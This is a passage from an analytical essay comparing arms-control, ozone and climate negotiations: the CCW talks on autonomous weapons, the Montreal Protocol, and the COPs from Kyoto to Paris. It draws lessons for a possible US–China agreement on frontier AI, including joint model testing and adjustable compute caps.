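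Support for negotiating on the basis of the rolling text grew quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 states declared themselves ready to do so in September 2025, and that more than 70 supported this a year later. But the text was also losing clauses. In January 2026 Human Rights Watch objected, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), to the deletion of a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to its users.

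The biggest cuts came on 4 September 2026, the last day of the final session, after the UN cameras were off and outside observers had left. *The Washington Post* reported that American and Russian diplomats had removed several safeguards. These included a requirement for humans to review targets that AI selects, according to the summary of the report in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* ("US and Russia reported to have weakened safety clauses in UN talks on AI weapons"), adds from the same report that the US and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, almost twice as many people as other delegations had, and that small delegations could not keep up with the changes. The deleted provisions reportedly also included one on predictable and reliable operation, so negotiators had either restored some of that language during the year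 or cut it in more than one round.

Before the final bargaining that evening, in den Bosch read into the record what the disputed definition meant, according to a United Nations transcript. It would depend on what a weapon is capable of doing, whatever its designers intended. The eight countries that wrote the 1962 memorandum on nuclear inspections had failed to give such an explanation of their text. Turkey then put its own reading on the record, saying that the text under negotiation created no new legal duties, should not lead to a binding treaty and did not require anyone to share source code or training data.

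All 128 members of the convention accepted the result, as the Dutch foreign minister announced in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), but they disagreed about what they had achieved. In the debate a week later, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in den Bosch called the report "a monumental result". Austria regretted "fundamental changes" that a few delegations had made at the last minute, but wanted treaty negotiations to start from what remained. The United States praised the definition and said that experts needed more time. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and China asked only for a mandate acceptable to everyone. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still called the text a sufficient basis for a treaty.

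### The November 2026 Review Conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Russia's objection to the rights of observers disrupted the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By midweek, 98 states favoured a binding agreement, by the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

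*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. It began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main provisions in brackets. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included a commitment to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and they were removed by half past three.

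The conference decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Nihon Jiji Shimbun, a Japanese news site, reported that the experts will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should bind states. Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames the United States as well as Russia, but the objections in this account of the last night came from Russia, so it is hard to tell what the United States would have accepted if Russia had dropped them.

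The 98 states could avoid the convention's consensus rule by seeking a treaty elsewhere, as Australia did for the test ban. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines took their negotiations outside the same convention in 1996 and signed a treaty the following year, without the United States, Russia or China. Such a treaty can change the behaviour of states that join and perhaps embarrass those that do not, but it would do little about a race between the military powers that stayed outside.

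### What differed

| Talks | Strongest states | Earlier trials of inspection | Industry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, 1992 | United States and Russia in favour | Many, at factories and military sites | Helped to design the inspections | In force since 1997 |
| Nuclear tests, 1996 | All five recognised nuclear powers accepted the text | Long trials of the seismic network | Weapons laboratories received other work | Adopted but not in force |
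| Biological weapons, 2001 | United States refused | Several, mostly outside the United States | American drug companies opposed random visits | No protocol |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | Russia opposed new restrictions and the United States wanted more expert work | None, as the draft had no inspectors | Turkey defended developers' secrets | Drafting continues to 2028 |

The consensus rule alone cannot explain these different results, because all four groups worked under it. The rule let any government in a group block a text. In 1992 the unhappy governments chose not to do so. In 1996 a single government did, but the majority had another forum and the support of the nuclear powers. The majority in 2026 could also turn to another forum, but could not bring Russia or the United States with it.

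Support from the strongest states is the explanation that best fits the outcomes. Both texts that became treaties had the support of Washington and Moscow when diplomats adopted them, and neither of the others did. But this is close to saying that an agreement needs the consent of the states it would constrain. It also does not explain why the United States accepted inspectors in chemical plants in 1992 but refused them in drug companies in 2001.

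Trial inspections and industry's involvement may be part of that explanation. Chemical companies had seen mock inspections and helped to write the rules, whereas the American government never ran a comparable programme with its drug companies. But the trials could equally have been a result of support for the treaty, since governments that want a treaty are more willing to practise for it. Biology is also harder to inspect than chemistry, and a different president was in office. The end of the Cold War and the 1991 Gulf War, in which coalition soldiers feared Iraqi gas, had also made 1992 an unusually good year for a ban on chemical weapons.

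Four cases are too few to separate these causes. Four factors that are each either present or absent can combine in 16 ways, and these cases cover at most four of those combinations. The cases are also well-known negotiations rather than a random sample, and the one on autonomous weapons is unfinished. The most informative missing case would be a treaty that the strongest states wanted but industry opposed and nobody had tested.

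The cases are better evidence of what a chair can do than of why governments agree. Von Wagner could finish a text because delegations had settled most of it and asked him to write the rest. Ramaker could not choose the number of votes needed to approve an inspection, and had to wait for American and Chinese officials to settle on 30. Tóth's compromises were much like von Wagner's, but he offered them to a government that objected to the whole design. A chair in talks on frontier AI would need Washington and Beijing to want an agreement first, though trial inspections of data centres could begin before then.

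## The ozone talks: agreed science and limits that could be revised

The chairs of the weapons talks produced working treaties only when the strongest states already wanted them. In the ozone talks, the largest producers disagreed almost to the end about how much to cut, yet they adopted a treaty in September 1987 and strengthened it within three years. Joint fact-finding helped them. In this process, experts from rival sides, or experts whom both sides trust, settle technical questions before or during the bargaining. It also helped that governments could tighten the limits later without negotiating a new treaty.

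The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, foam and spray cans, release chlorine in this layer, destroying ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, cut their use by 30 per cent and capped its factories' capacity to make CFCs.

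### A convention without numbers

In Vienna in March 1985, 43 governments met to complete a framework convention and, if possible, a protocol with limits. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019) recounts that the United States wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, while the EC would recommend only a 30 per cent reduction. Each side wanted the other to adopt the measure it had already taken. The Vienna Convention therefore committed its members to research and data exchange but set no limits.

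The conference did agree to call for scientific and economic workshops, followed by new talks aimed at a protocol in 1987. Two months later British scientists reported what became known as the ozone hole, a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that nobody had predicted.

### From Leesburg to Würzburg

Officials, scientists, environmental groups and companies discussed how to control CFCs at one of these workshops, in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1986. They could compare the options without defending a national position. According to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), the workshops were the first meetings in the process where industry was more than an observer.

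On 16 September, days after Leesburg, the main American industry group dropped its total opposition to controls and accepted a global limit on the growth of CFC capacity. It's hard to say how much the workshop contributed to this. A lawsuit had forced the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to decide by November 1987 whether to regulate CFCs at home, so American companies had a good reason to prefer a treaty that would bind their foreign competitors too.

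Formal talks resumed in Geneva in December 1986 with 25 governments, about half the number the organisers had expected. China and India stayed away. A second round, in Vienna in February 1987, ended with American and European delegates predicting quite different rates of ozone loss. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who headed the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), feared that governments would use the scientific dispute as an excuse to do nothing.

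UNEP then invited the leading modellers to Würzburg, in West Germany, on 9 and 10 April. Each ran the same nine scenarios, from mild limits to severe ones, on their own computer model. Tolba said in UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) that the results were very similar, and that most of the differences between models were smaller than each model's own margin of error. Negotiators could now use one representative model to estimate how any proposed limit would affect ozone. A true worldwide freeze on CFC emissions, for example, would keep ozone loss below 2 per cent by 2050.

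Scientists at the next round also compared chemicals by rating how much ozone a kilogram of each would destroy, with CFC-11 rated 1. In 1985 the world made about 160 million kilograms of CFC-113, which was rated 0.8 and so counted as 128 million. It made only about 10 million kilograms of halon 1301, used in fire extinguishers, but this was rated 10 and so counted as 100 million. With these ratings, a treaty could set one limit for a group of chemicals and let each country cut whichever it could most easily do without.

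The agreement had gaps. UNEP had not invited Japan to Würzburg, and the Japanese delegate said his country's expert would have to examine the findings. European manufacturers disputed the assumptions about growth. More seriously, the models gave similar results but were all wrong about Antarctica, because they left out chemical reactions on the icy clouds that form there in winter. Negotiators set the ozone hole aside because nobody had yet explained it. After the Würzburg meeting, opponents had one less argument for delay, but the findings did not show that any particular limit would be safe.

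### How a freeze became a 50 per cent cut

By late April, when delegates returned to Geneva, the EC was willing to accept a freeze at 1986 levels and then a 20 per cent cut. A National Security Council paper set out the American plan, which began the same way but went on to cuts of "up to" 50 and then 95 per cent, if the science supported them. Tolba asked for more than either, with a freeze in 1990 and then a further 20 per cent cut every two years, which would end production by 2000.

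An Austrian diplomat, Winfried Lang, chaired the talks, but Tolba took over the disputed article on limits. He met privately with the heads of a few delegations, including the United States, Britain, the European Commission, Canada, Norway, Japan and the Soviet Union. He then wrote his own text, which was much weaker than his opening demand. It included a freeze, a cut of 20 per cent and a further cut of 30 per cent, for a total cut of 50 per cent.

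Tolba offered two versions of the last cut. It would take place either after six years if a majority of members voted for it, or after eight years unless two-thirds voted against it. If the treaty had 30 members, supporters would need 16 votes under the first rule but only 11 under the second.

No delegation formally accepted the text. According to *Ozone Protection Negotiations*, a memorandum by a senior American official (Negroponte, 1987), Canada, the Nordic countries, Switzerland and New Zealand thought it might be too weak, while the EC, Japan and the Soviet Union thought it might be too strong. Most of them still expected the final treaty to look much like this text.

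The American government was divided. The Interior Department and the White House science office opposed any cut beyond 20 per cent, while the State Department and the EPA supported Tolba's text. The Senate had voted 80 to 2 for an automatic cut of at least 50 per cent. President Reagan's instructions of 25 June kept the larger cut.

Tolba's group met again in Brussels at the end of June, and the EC, Japan and the Soviet Union still did not endorse the extra 30 per cent cut. He put it in the next draft anyway, keeping only the version in which the cut would take effect unless a two-thirds vote stopped it. A footnote in UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol on [Chlorofluorocarbons] [and Other Ozone-Depleting Substances]* (1987) states that Tolba had inserted every figure in the article. In a letter to the White House, the U.S. State Department (1987) wrote that the text had no legal status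 but that people would undoubtedly present it as a "broad informal consensus".

The EC gave way in Montreal that September. Belgium and Denmark had privately supported most of the American proposals, and West Germany had said in April that it could legally ban CFCs altogether. The treaty also made the larger cut easier to accept by letting the EC's members meet the consumption limits jointly and letting the Soviet Union count factories it was already building.

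Negotiators still had to decide how many countries must ratify the treaty before it took effect. The Americans wanted the ratifying countries to account for such a high share of world consumption that one or two large consumers could have delayed the treaty. New Zealand's chief delegate, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty*, compared this to "basing votes at the International Whaling Commission on the size of your catch". Delegates settled on ratification by 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption. Unlike the test ban's list of 44 named states, this rule gave no small country a veto. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, less than 16 months after its adoption.

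### Was Tolba a mediator?

As mediators do, Tolba listened to each side in private and wrote a compromise that he could not impose. But he also campaigned publicly for an end to CFC production, and the Americans had urged him to take an active part. Spector warns that a secretariat that takes an active part in a negotiation may lose its standing as an impartial mediator.

Tolba's bias may have helped him with the governments that wanted deep cuts. In Kydd's model, a state believes a mediator who tells it to settle for less if the mediator shares its goals. Canada and the Nordic countries could believe Tolba when he offered a 50 per cent cut, because he wanted 100 per cent. The same bias gave the EC little reason to trust him, and the EC was still resisting after two rounds of his private meetings. He is perhaps best described as an advocate whom the parties allowed to draft the text. The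 risk to them was limited, because he represented no country that made CFCs and any delegation could reject his figures in Montreal.

His small meetings had a drawback, since the Brussels group included no developing country. In April, Ghana's delegate had complained that very few experts from developing countries were taking part, and Colombia's delegate had objected that working papers were not available in Spanish. China and India did not sign in 1987. Both had large populations who would soon want refrigerators, so their growing demand could have offset much of the richer countries' cuts.

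### Terms that could change

The Montreal Protocol required a freeze in 1989, a 20 per cent cut in 1993 and a 50 per cent cut in 1998. It also required members to review these limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with a report from independent experts before each review. The experts present options and do not represent governments, and the technology panel recruits people from industry who know which substitutes work. The reviews gave governments a regular occasion to act on new data, whereas the test ban talks lost their technical basis when new data undermined the nuclear experts' report of 1958.

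The treaty's members soon needed to revise its limits. Weeks after the signing, scientists reported the largest Antarctic ozone loss yet recorded, and in March 1988 an international panel found that ozone was also thinning over populated regions. That September Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, said for the first time that countries must go beyond the treaty's cuts, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. In London in 1990, members agreed to end CFC production by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrial countries.

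They could move this fast because the treaty distinguishes two kinds of change. An amendment, which may add a new chemical, binds only the states that ratify it. An adjustment, which tightens the limits on a chemical already covered, takes effect automatically for every member. Members try to reach consensus on adjustments but can adopt them by a two-thirds vote, which in 1987 had to include countries with at least half of members' consumption of the chemicals. A government can therefore be bound by a limit it voted against, though it may withdraw from the treaty.

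Developing countries that used little CFC received a ten-year grace period, during which their use could grow. That was not enough for China and India, which wanted help paying for substitutes. The London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. Donors and recipients hold seven seats each on its committee, and a decision needs a majority of both groups. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Contributions to the fund had reached $5 billion by November 2023, and experts estimate that it needs another $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion for 2027–29, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026).

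### Barrett's argument

No world police force makes states keep treaties, so the economist Scott Barrett argues that an environmental treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that each country is better off joining than staying out, and better off complying than cheating. Otherwise countries will free-ride, enjoying a repaired ozone layer while others pay for it. Barrett adds in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000) that countries can always renegotiate, so a threat deters only if the countries making it would still want to carry it out when the time came.

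The Montreal Protocol bans trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, between members and non-members. Suppose that joining costs a country 10, while staying out costs it 0.2 in lost trade for each member. When the treaty has 30 members, staying out costs 6, so the country doesn't join. When it has 60, staying out costs 12, so the country joins, which makes joining more attractive to the remaining non-members.

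Trade bans also hurt the countries that impose them, so outsiders might expect members to back down. Barrett argues that leakage makes the threat believable. If members cut production and outsiders do not, factories and sales will move to the outsiders, which gives members a selfish reason to keep out the outsiders' goods. The fund made the threat fairer, because poor countries were not being punished for refusing a cost they could not afford.

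For a long time, the threat of trade restrictions was enough. When Russia said in the 1990s that it could not meet its deadline, other members hinted at restrictions and it eventually complied, though it also received foreign money to close its factories. Barrett (2008) wrote in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that nobody had yet needed to impose the restrictions on non-members. In November 2025 members suspended North Korea's right to trade in a group of controlled chemicals, the first time they had done this to any country.

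The cost and benefit estimates that Barrett cites complicate his argument. In 1988 the EPA put the treaty's cost to the United States at $21 billion and its benefits at $3,575 billion, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer over many decades. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained $1,373 billion. Even if the EPA had overstated that figure by a factor of fifty, acting alone would still have been worthwhile.

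So the United States did not need the threat of a trade ban to cut its own CFCs. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2011), Sunstein concludes that perceived costs and benefits largely explain why the country accepted limits on CFCs but not on greenhouse gases. In a reply published with the article, Daniel Magraw doubted that cost-benefit analysis is reliable enough to support this conclusion. Barrett's argument better fits the countries that followed. More than $2 trillion of the estimated American benefit depended on their cuts, which gave the United States good reason to offer them money and threaten trade restrictions.

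### The CFC-11 that should not have existed

Members had agreed to end nearly all CFC production worldwide by 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012. The increase was some 13,000 tonnes a year, only about 4 per cent of world production in 1985, yet the researchers detected it in air samples from remote stations.

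No government had declared this production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British group, found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 scientists compared readings at stations in South Korea and Japan with wind patterns and traced around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government raided factories and tightened its controls, and emissions soon fell back.

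The treaty passed this test, but slowly. Members' own reports had not revealed the increase, and it was discovered about five years after it began. Scientists could find the source partly because they happened to have monitoring stations downwind, and much of the world has no such stations. They are still trying to explain why measured emissions of another controlled gas, HFC-23, exceed what countries report.

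A five-year delay did little harm, because the ozone layer responds to decades of emissions. The loss from being cheated, *L* in the earlier bet, was small. If *L* is a tenth of *B*, the gain from mutual restraint, a state should sign unless it puts the chance of cheating above 91 per cent. The threshold in the earlier example was 9 per cent.

### Was ozone simply easy?

The usual explanation for the Montreal Protocol's success is that few companies made CFCs, substitutes were available, and DuPont, the largest producer, came to support controls. The first point is sound. In 1986 the United States, Japan and the EC accounted for about 90 per cent of production and consumption, and the Stimson Center cites a count of only 15 manufacturers.

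The second point is partly hindsight. *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (Benedick, 1987), a set of briefing papers by the chief American negotiator, includes a letter from the secretary of state, George Shultz. Shultz thought American industry could manage a 20 per cent cut with existing products and methods, but that the next 30 per cent would require substitutes. Governments agreed to the larger cut before the substitutes were on the market, partly to persuade companies to develop them.

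DuPont changed its position in stages. In 1986 it supported limiting the growth of CFCs and said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. It waited until March 1988, after the treaty was signed and the new findings on ozone came out, to promise that it would stop making CFCs. Barrett accepts that the starting conditions were unusually favourable, since the companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make their replacements, but DuPont's promise can't explain the treaty because it came later.

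### What frontier AI shares with ozone

Frontier AI also has few producers. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable models, and they depend on even fewer chipmakers. But CFC users had to keep buying the chemical, whereas anyone who obtains a copy of a trained model can keep using it.

The largest difference between CFCs and AI is the availability of substitutes. People who bought CFCs wanted cold food or soft foam, which another chemical could provide. The ability that makes an AI model valuable, such as finding flaws in software, is often the one that makes it dangerous. Developers could replace some general models with narrower ones, but they have no safer product that does everything a restricted model would have done. AI companies therefore have less to gain from a limit than DuPont did.

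AI also has no equivalent of the atmosphere, which mixes everyone's emissions and lets outsiders sample them. A secret training run leaves no such trace, and finding one five years later could be far too late. Governments already sponsor scientific assessments of AI, but these offer no accepted way to calculate how much a given cap on training compute would reduce the danger. Without such a method, it is also hard to show a government that it would benefit from restraint even if it acted alone.

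American and Chinese experts could copy part of the Würzburg meeting by each testing the same openly published model for the same dangerous abilities and comparing their results. Neither country would have to reveal its secret models. The testers would learn whether any disagreement came from their methods or their assumptions. Even if they agreed, they might both have missed something, as the ozone modellers did.

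The ozone agreement's trade limits would be harder to copy for AI. Members could believably threaten to restrict trade with outsiders, because they would otherwise lose customers and investment to countries that don't limit AI. But a trade ban works best when a large group of countries faces a smaller one, and no group without both the United States and China could easily coerce either. Washington also already restricts chip sales to China, so it could not threaten to start doing so. It would have to relax those restrictions first or find another penalty.

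Adjustable limits fit AI better. Because training methods keep improving, negotiators would want to keep lowering a cap on training compute without sending a new treaty to the US Senate each time. Between two governments, a two-thirds vote would require both to agree, but Tolba's choice of default would still matter. If the cap changed only when both agreed, either could block a reduction, whereas a cap that fell every year unless both agreed to stop would let either insist on one. The other could still leave the treaty, so the rule would hold only if leaving were worse for it than accepting the lower cap.

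## The climate talks: when delegations accept or reject a chair's text

Tolba's figures survived in the ozone talks although no delegation had formally accepted them. Chairs of the climate talks have tried much the same thing in far larger conferences. Under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, nearly every government meets once a year at a Conference of the Parties (COP), usually with a minister from the host country in the chair. Delegates have accepted some chairs' texts and refused others that differed little in content.

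The chair has unusual power because governments never adopted a rule on voting. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–11 December 1997* (1997) records that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected to adopting the other rules without it, so the conference kept applying the draft rules without the one on voting. Decisions therefore need consensus, and the chair judges whether it has been reached.

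### Kyoto, 1997

Raúl Estrada Oyuela, an Argentine diplomat, chaired the negotiations on the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission limits for industrial countries. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge 2000) shows that he began with almost no right to draft anything and that governments extended it one step at a time. In 1996 they let him summarise their proposals without saying whose they were. Samoa then wanted a "framework text" and China only a "compilation", so governments asked him for a "framework compilation", which reproduced the proposals word for word. In April 1997 he issued a negotiating text without the proposers' names. In October he tried out a consolidated text on a representative group of countries before publishing it. Over 430 pages of proposals became a 25-page protocol, according to *Texts*, a chapter of a later book by Depledge.

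On the eve of the Kyoto conference, China still complained that Estrada had suppressed a paper in which developing countries gave six reasons for rejecting multi-year emission budgets. Estrada replied that he had included only what delegates had discussed in October.

Estrada shortened the conference because he thought extra time would only let delegates repeat their arguments. He recalled in the Lowy Institute's *Kyoto Protocol 20 years later* that he went to his hotel to rest on the final night. The main committee began its last session at one in the morning on 11 December, and he took tired delegates through the text article by article, bringing the gavel down quickly. Developing countries opposed emissions trading, which lets one country buy another's unused allowance, so he proposed three sentences that left the rules for later. China, India and others also opposed an article on voluntary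 limits for developing countries, which the United States wanted. He deleted it because he found no consensus for it.

Both sides lost something that night, and both had watched Estrada build the text for more than two years. That probably helped him get it adopted as much as gavelling it through quickly did. But he had no such influence over the US Senate, which had voted 95 to 0 that July against any treaty that bound industrial countries but not developing ones. President Clinton never submitted the protocol to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001.

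### The Hague and Bonn

In November 2000 governments met in The Hague to settle how the Kyoto Protocol would work, including how much credit a country could claim for carbon that its forests absorb. The chair, Dutch environment minister Jan Pronk, issued a compromise paper on Thursday evening, a day before the conference was due to end. Every major group found something in it that it could not accept. During the last night a few European ministers worked out a deal on forests with the Americans, without the involvement of developing countries. Other European ministers refused the deal, and Pronk suspended the conference.

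Pronk tried again in Bonn in July 2001 with a new compromise, and this time ministers accepted. *Fixing Climate Governance*, a policy brief, cites the collapse in The Hague and the modest advance in Bonn as evidence that managing a negotiation well is crucial. Pronk did manage the second meeting better, and he circulated a draft weeks in advance.

Bush's withdrawal had also changed what the remaining governments wanted. The protocol could take effect only if its members included industrial countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States had produced 36.1 per cent, which left 63.9. The protocol could not take effect without Russia's 17.4 per cent. Losing Japan's 8.5 would have left 55.4, so the loss of either Canada or Australia as well would have blocked it. These countries could therefore ask for a lot, and in Bonn they obtained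 generous forest credits. The Europeans accepted concessions much like those they had refused in The Hague, because the alternative was now no protocol at all. The talks were also better managed in Bonn, so we cannot tell from the outcome how much was due to the management and how much to the changed bargain.

### Copenhagen and Cancún

The 2009 conference in Copenhagen was supposed to produce a comprehensive climate deal. The Danish government had quietly prepared a compromise draft, and on the second day *The Guardian* published it. Many developing countries took the "Danish text" as proof that the hosts and a few rich countries had already decided the outcome.

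According to *The management of multilateral negotiations* (Monheim, 2015), Connie Hedegaard, the climate minister, then handed the chair to the prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, after months of rivalry between their offices. About 30 leaders bargained over the final deal while some 90 others waited outside. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa then settled the main points in a still smaller meeting. When the rest of the conference saw the result, Rasmussen called for a vote and admitted that he did not know "your rules". Venezuela, Bolivia, Sudan, Tuvalu and others objected, and the conference only "took note" of the Copenhagen Accord, so the accord had no formal standing.

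A year later, in Cancún, the conference adopted much of the same content, including a goal of keeping warming below 2 °C, national pledges to limit emissions, and a promise of $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, had promised all year that there would be "no Mexican text". She let delegates join the small groups and asked pairs of ministers, one from a rich country and one from a developing one, to work on the hardest questions. On the last day she issued a compromise text anyway. Eco-Business' *Hope for Cancun talks in final hours* reported that delegates applauded for several minutes before the plenary had debated the text.

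Only Bolivia refused to accept the text. According to live notes that the Green Party of Canada published, apparently from Cancún, Bolivia's delegate objected to the system of voluntary pledges and called the text on the Kyoto Protocol unacceptable. Espinosa ruled that consensus did not mean unanimity and did not give one delegation a veto, and she brought down the gavel.

### What it costs to overrule an objector

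Monheim calls Espinosa's ruling a borderline decision. Under the usual meaning of consensus it was wrong, because Bolivia had formally objected. The ruling stood because almost all the other delegations wanted the agreement, trusted Espinosa, and did not need Bolivia to carry it out.

Ignoring an objection from Russia had greater consequences. At the 2012 conference in Doha, the Qatari chair gavelled through an extension of the Kyoto Protocol while the Russian delegate was trying to object. The following June, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine refused to approve the agenda of one of the convention's two standing committees unless it included a discussion of how decisions are made, and the committee lost its whole two-week session. Decision-making has been on governments' agenda ever since. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports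 that they again failed to agree on it in November 2026.

India had a similar experience at the 2024 conference in Baku, where the chair adopted a target for climate finance before India's delegate could speak. The delegate then called the adoption "stage-managed", but the target stood. A chair can apparently overrule even a large country if the decision does not require that country to do anything, though the country may retaliate later in the process. A chair could not overrule the United States or China this way in talks on limiting their own AI systems.

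### How much did management matter?

Monheim, then at the London School of Economics, interviewed 55 people for about an hour each, including senior negotiators from every coalition, UN officials, the host governments' organisers and outside observers. All of them said the Copenhagen process had not been transparent and 97 per cent said it had shut people out, whereas 76 per cent said the Cancún process was transparent and 87 per cent said it was inclusive. Monheim picks out four things that organisers can influence: how open the process is, how capable the organisers are, how much authority the president has, and whether delegates explain their interests or merely trade positions.

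Monheim found little change in power or interests between 2009 and 2010, though both should have changed if they decide negotiations. All the major powers backed the compromise in Copenhagen, but it still failed. In a post for an LSE blog, Monheim extends the argument to Paris, where the major powers again supported the final package.

This is good evidence that the support of the great powers was not enough, but weaker evidence that management made the difference. The paper's quotations date from 2011, when people already knew which summit had succeeded and may therefore have remembered its chair more kindly. Cancún was also easier, because delegates had the Copenhagen Accord to work from and had given up on a comprehensive treaty. Monheim acknowledges this "stepping stone" effect, and also that fear of a second failure made governments more willing to settle.

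A wider comparison has the same difficulty. In *The 'power of process'*, Monheim (2013) adds trade talks, which failed in Seattle and later succeeded in Doha, and biosafety talks, which failed in Cartagena but led to a protocol a year later. In both cases, as in the climate talks, the failure came first, so the successful chairs could learn from it and the delegations had just lived through it.

Small amounts of goodwill are likely to matter in a conference this large. Suppose a text passes only if none of 190 states objects, and each state has a 1 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others. The text then has a 15 per cent chance of passing. If a trusted chair cuts each state's chance of objecting to 0.1 per cent, the text's chance of passing rises to 83 per cent. With only two states, the same improvement raises it from 98 to 99.8 per cent. Real states object in groups, which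 makes the effect smaller, but the goodwill that comes from inclusion still matters most where many governments can each block a text that few of them feel strongly about.

### Paris, 2015

In Geneva in February 2015, Ahmed Djoghlaf of Algeria and Daniel Reifsnyder of the United States, who were chairing the talks, let delegations add whatever they thought was missing from the draft for the Paris conference, and it grew to nearly 90 pages. That October the chairs issued a clean draft of 20 pages. Developing countries complained that it left out their main demands, and South Africa's delegate, speaking for them, compared their treatment to apartheid. They refused to negotiate until every government had put its essential points back in. Within a week the draft had more than 50 pages.

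The October draft was much easier to read than the Geneva one, but the cuts had removed the passages that showed developing countries their proposals were still under consideration. The French presidency could cut the text again two months later because it did so in stages that every delegation could see. Laurent Fabius, the foreign minister, took over a 48-page draft halfway through the conference. He published two shorter versions, each with fewer options, and met privately with delegations between them. On Saturday 12 December he presented a final version and asked delegations to accept or reject it.

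Oral consultation had limits. Gurdial Singh Nijar of Malaysia, who spoke for a group of developing countries that included China and India, told Third World Resurgence that the presidency had read Article 4.4 aloud to the group, which thought the wording "a little convoluted" but agreed to it. As quoted in The Hans India (2016), the article said that developed countries "shall" continue to take the lead with economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, while developing countries "should" continue their efforts.

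American lawyers noticed the word "shall" only that afternoon. It would have made developed countries' targets a legal duty, and the Obama administration would then probably have needed the consent of a hostile Senate. The Americans refused to join unless the word was changed to "should". Lederman (2015) explains the legal problem in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord*.

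Some delegations thought that such a serious change would reopen the whole text, and Nicaragua saw a chance to improve its terms. According to The New Daily's *Gaffe almost destroyed climate deal* (2015), Barack Obama and Raúl Castro, the Cuban leader, telephoned the Nicaraguans, and China lobbied other countries to accept the change. Fabius then had a clerk read out a list of typographical errors that included "shall". E&E News' *How the world solved the 'shall' crisis* reports that the clerk read the change quickly, and that few people in the hall noticed activists and State Department staff exchanging relieved glances. Fabius gavelled the agreement through at 7:26 p.m., and Nicaragua was able to speak only afterwards.

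Accounts differ on whether the stronger word was a mistake. Bodansky (2016), an American scholar of international law, describes it as an error that turned an intentionally non-binding provision into a binding one. Tosi Mpanu Mpanu, who led the delegation of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said "nobody's buying that", according to Quartz's *A single word almost wrecked the landmark Paris climate-change agreement*. Nijar's account fits either view. The drafters may have made a mistake, but the presidency had already used the stronger word to win a group's agreement.

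The episode supports both sides of the argument over power. Presidents rescued the text by telephone, and no small country could have had a verb changed so late. But the other delegations also had to let the correction pass, and France had given them reasons to do so by consulting them patiently for a year.

### Targets that states set for themselves

Delegates in Paris also had less to object to than their predecessors, because each government could choose its own target. The *2015 Paris Agreement* (Centre for International Law, 2015) requires members to submit a national target and a new one every five years, but doesn't require members to meet them. Earlier treaties were stricter. The Montreal Protocol imposed common limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, and the Kyoto Protocol set a figure for each industrial country. Choosing their own targets allowed China and India to take part in a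 way they had refused in 1997.

This made agreement easier but left limiting emissions mostly to national politics. UNEP estimates that global emissions were still rising in 2024. Forecasts of warming have fallen since 2015, but solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper in those years, so it is hard to say how much the agreement contributed. Kyoto was stricter, but it covered a shrinking share of global emissions, and Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target.

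The softened verb did not keep the United States in the agreement either. Obama joined without Senate approval, so Donald Trump could leave without it, and did in 2020. Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump withdrew again with effect from January 2026.

Washington and Beijing would probably find it easiest to agree on AI limits that each country sets for itself. Those limits would probably also be the least reassuring, because a government that fears losing a race gains little from a promise that its rival wrote and can change on its own.

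### Antalya, 2026

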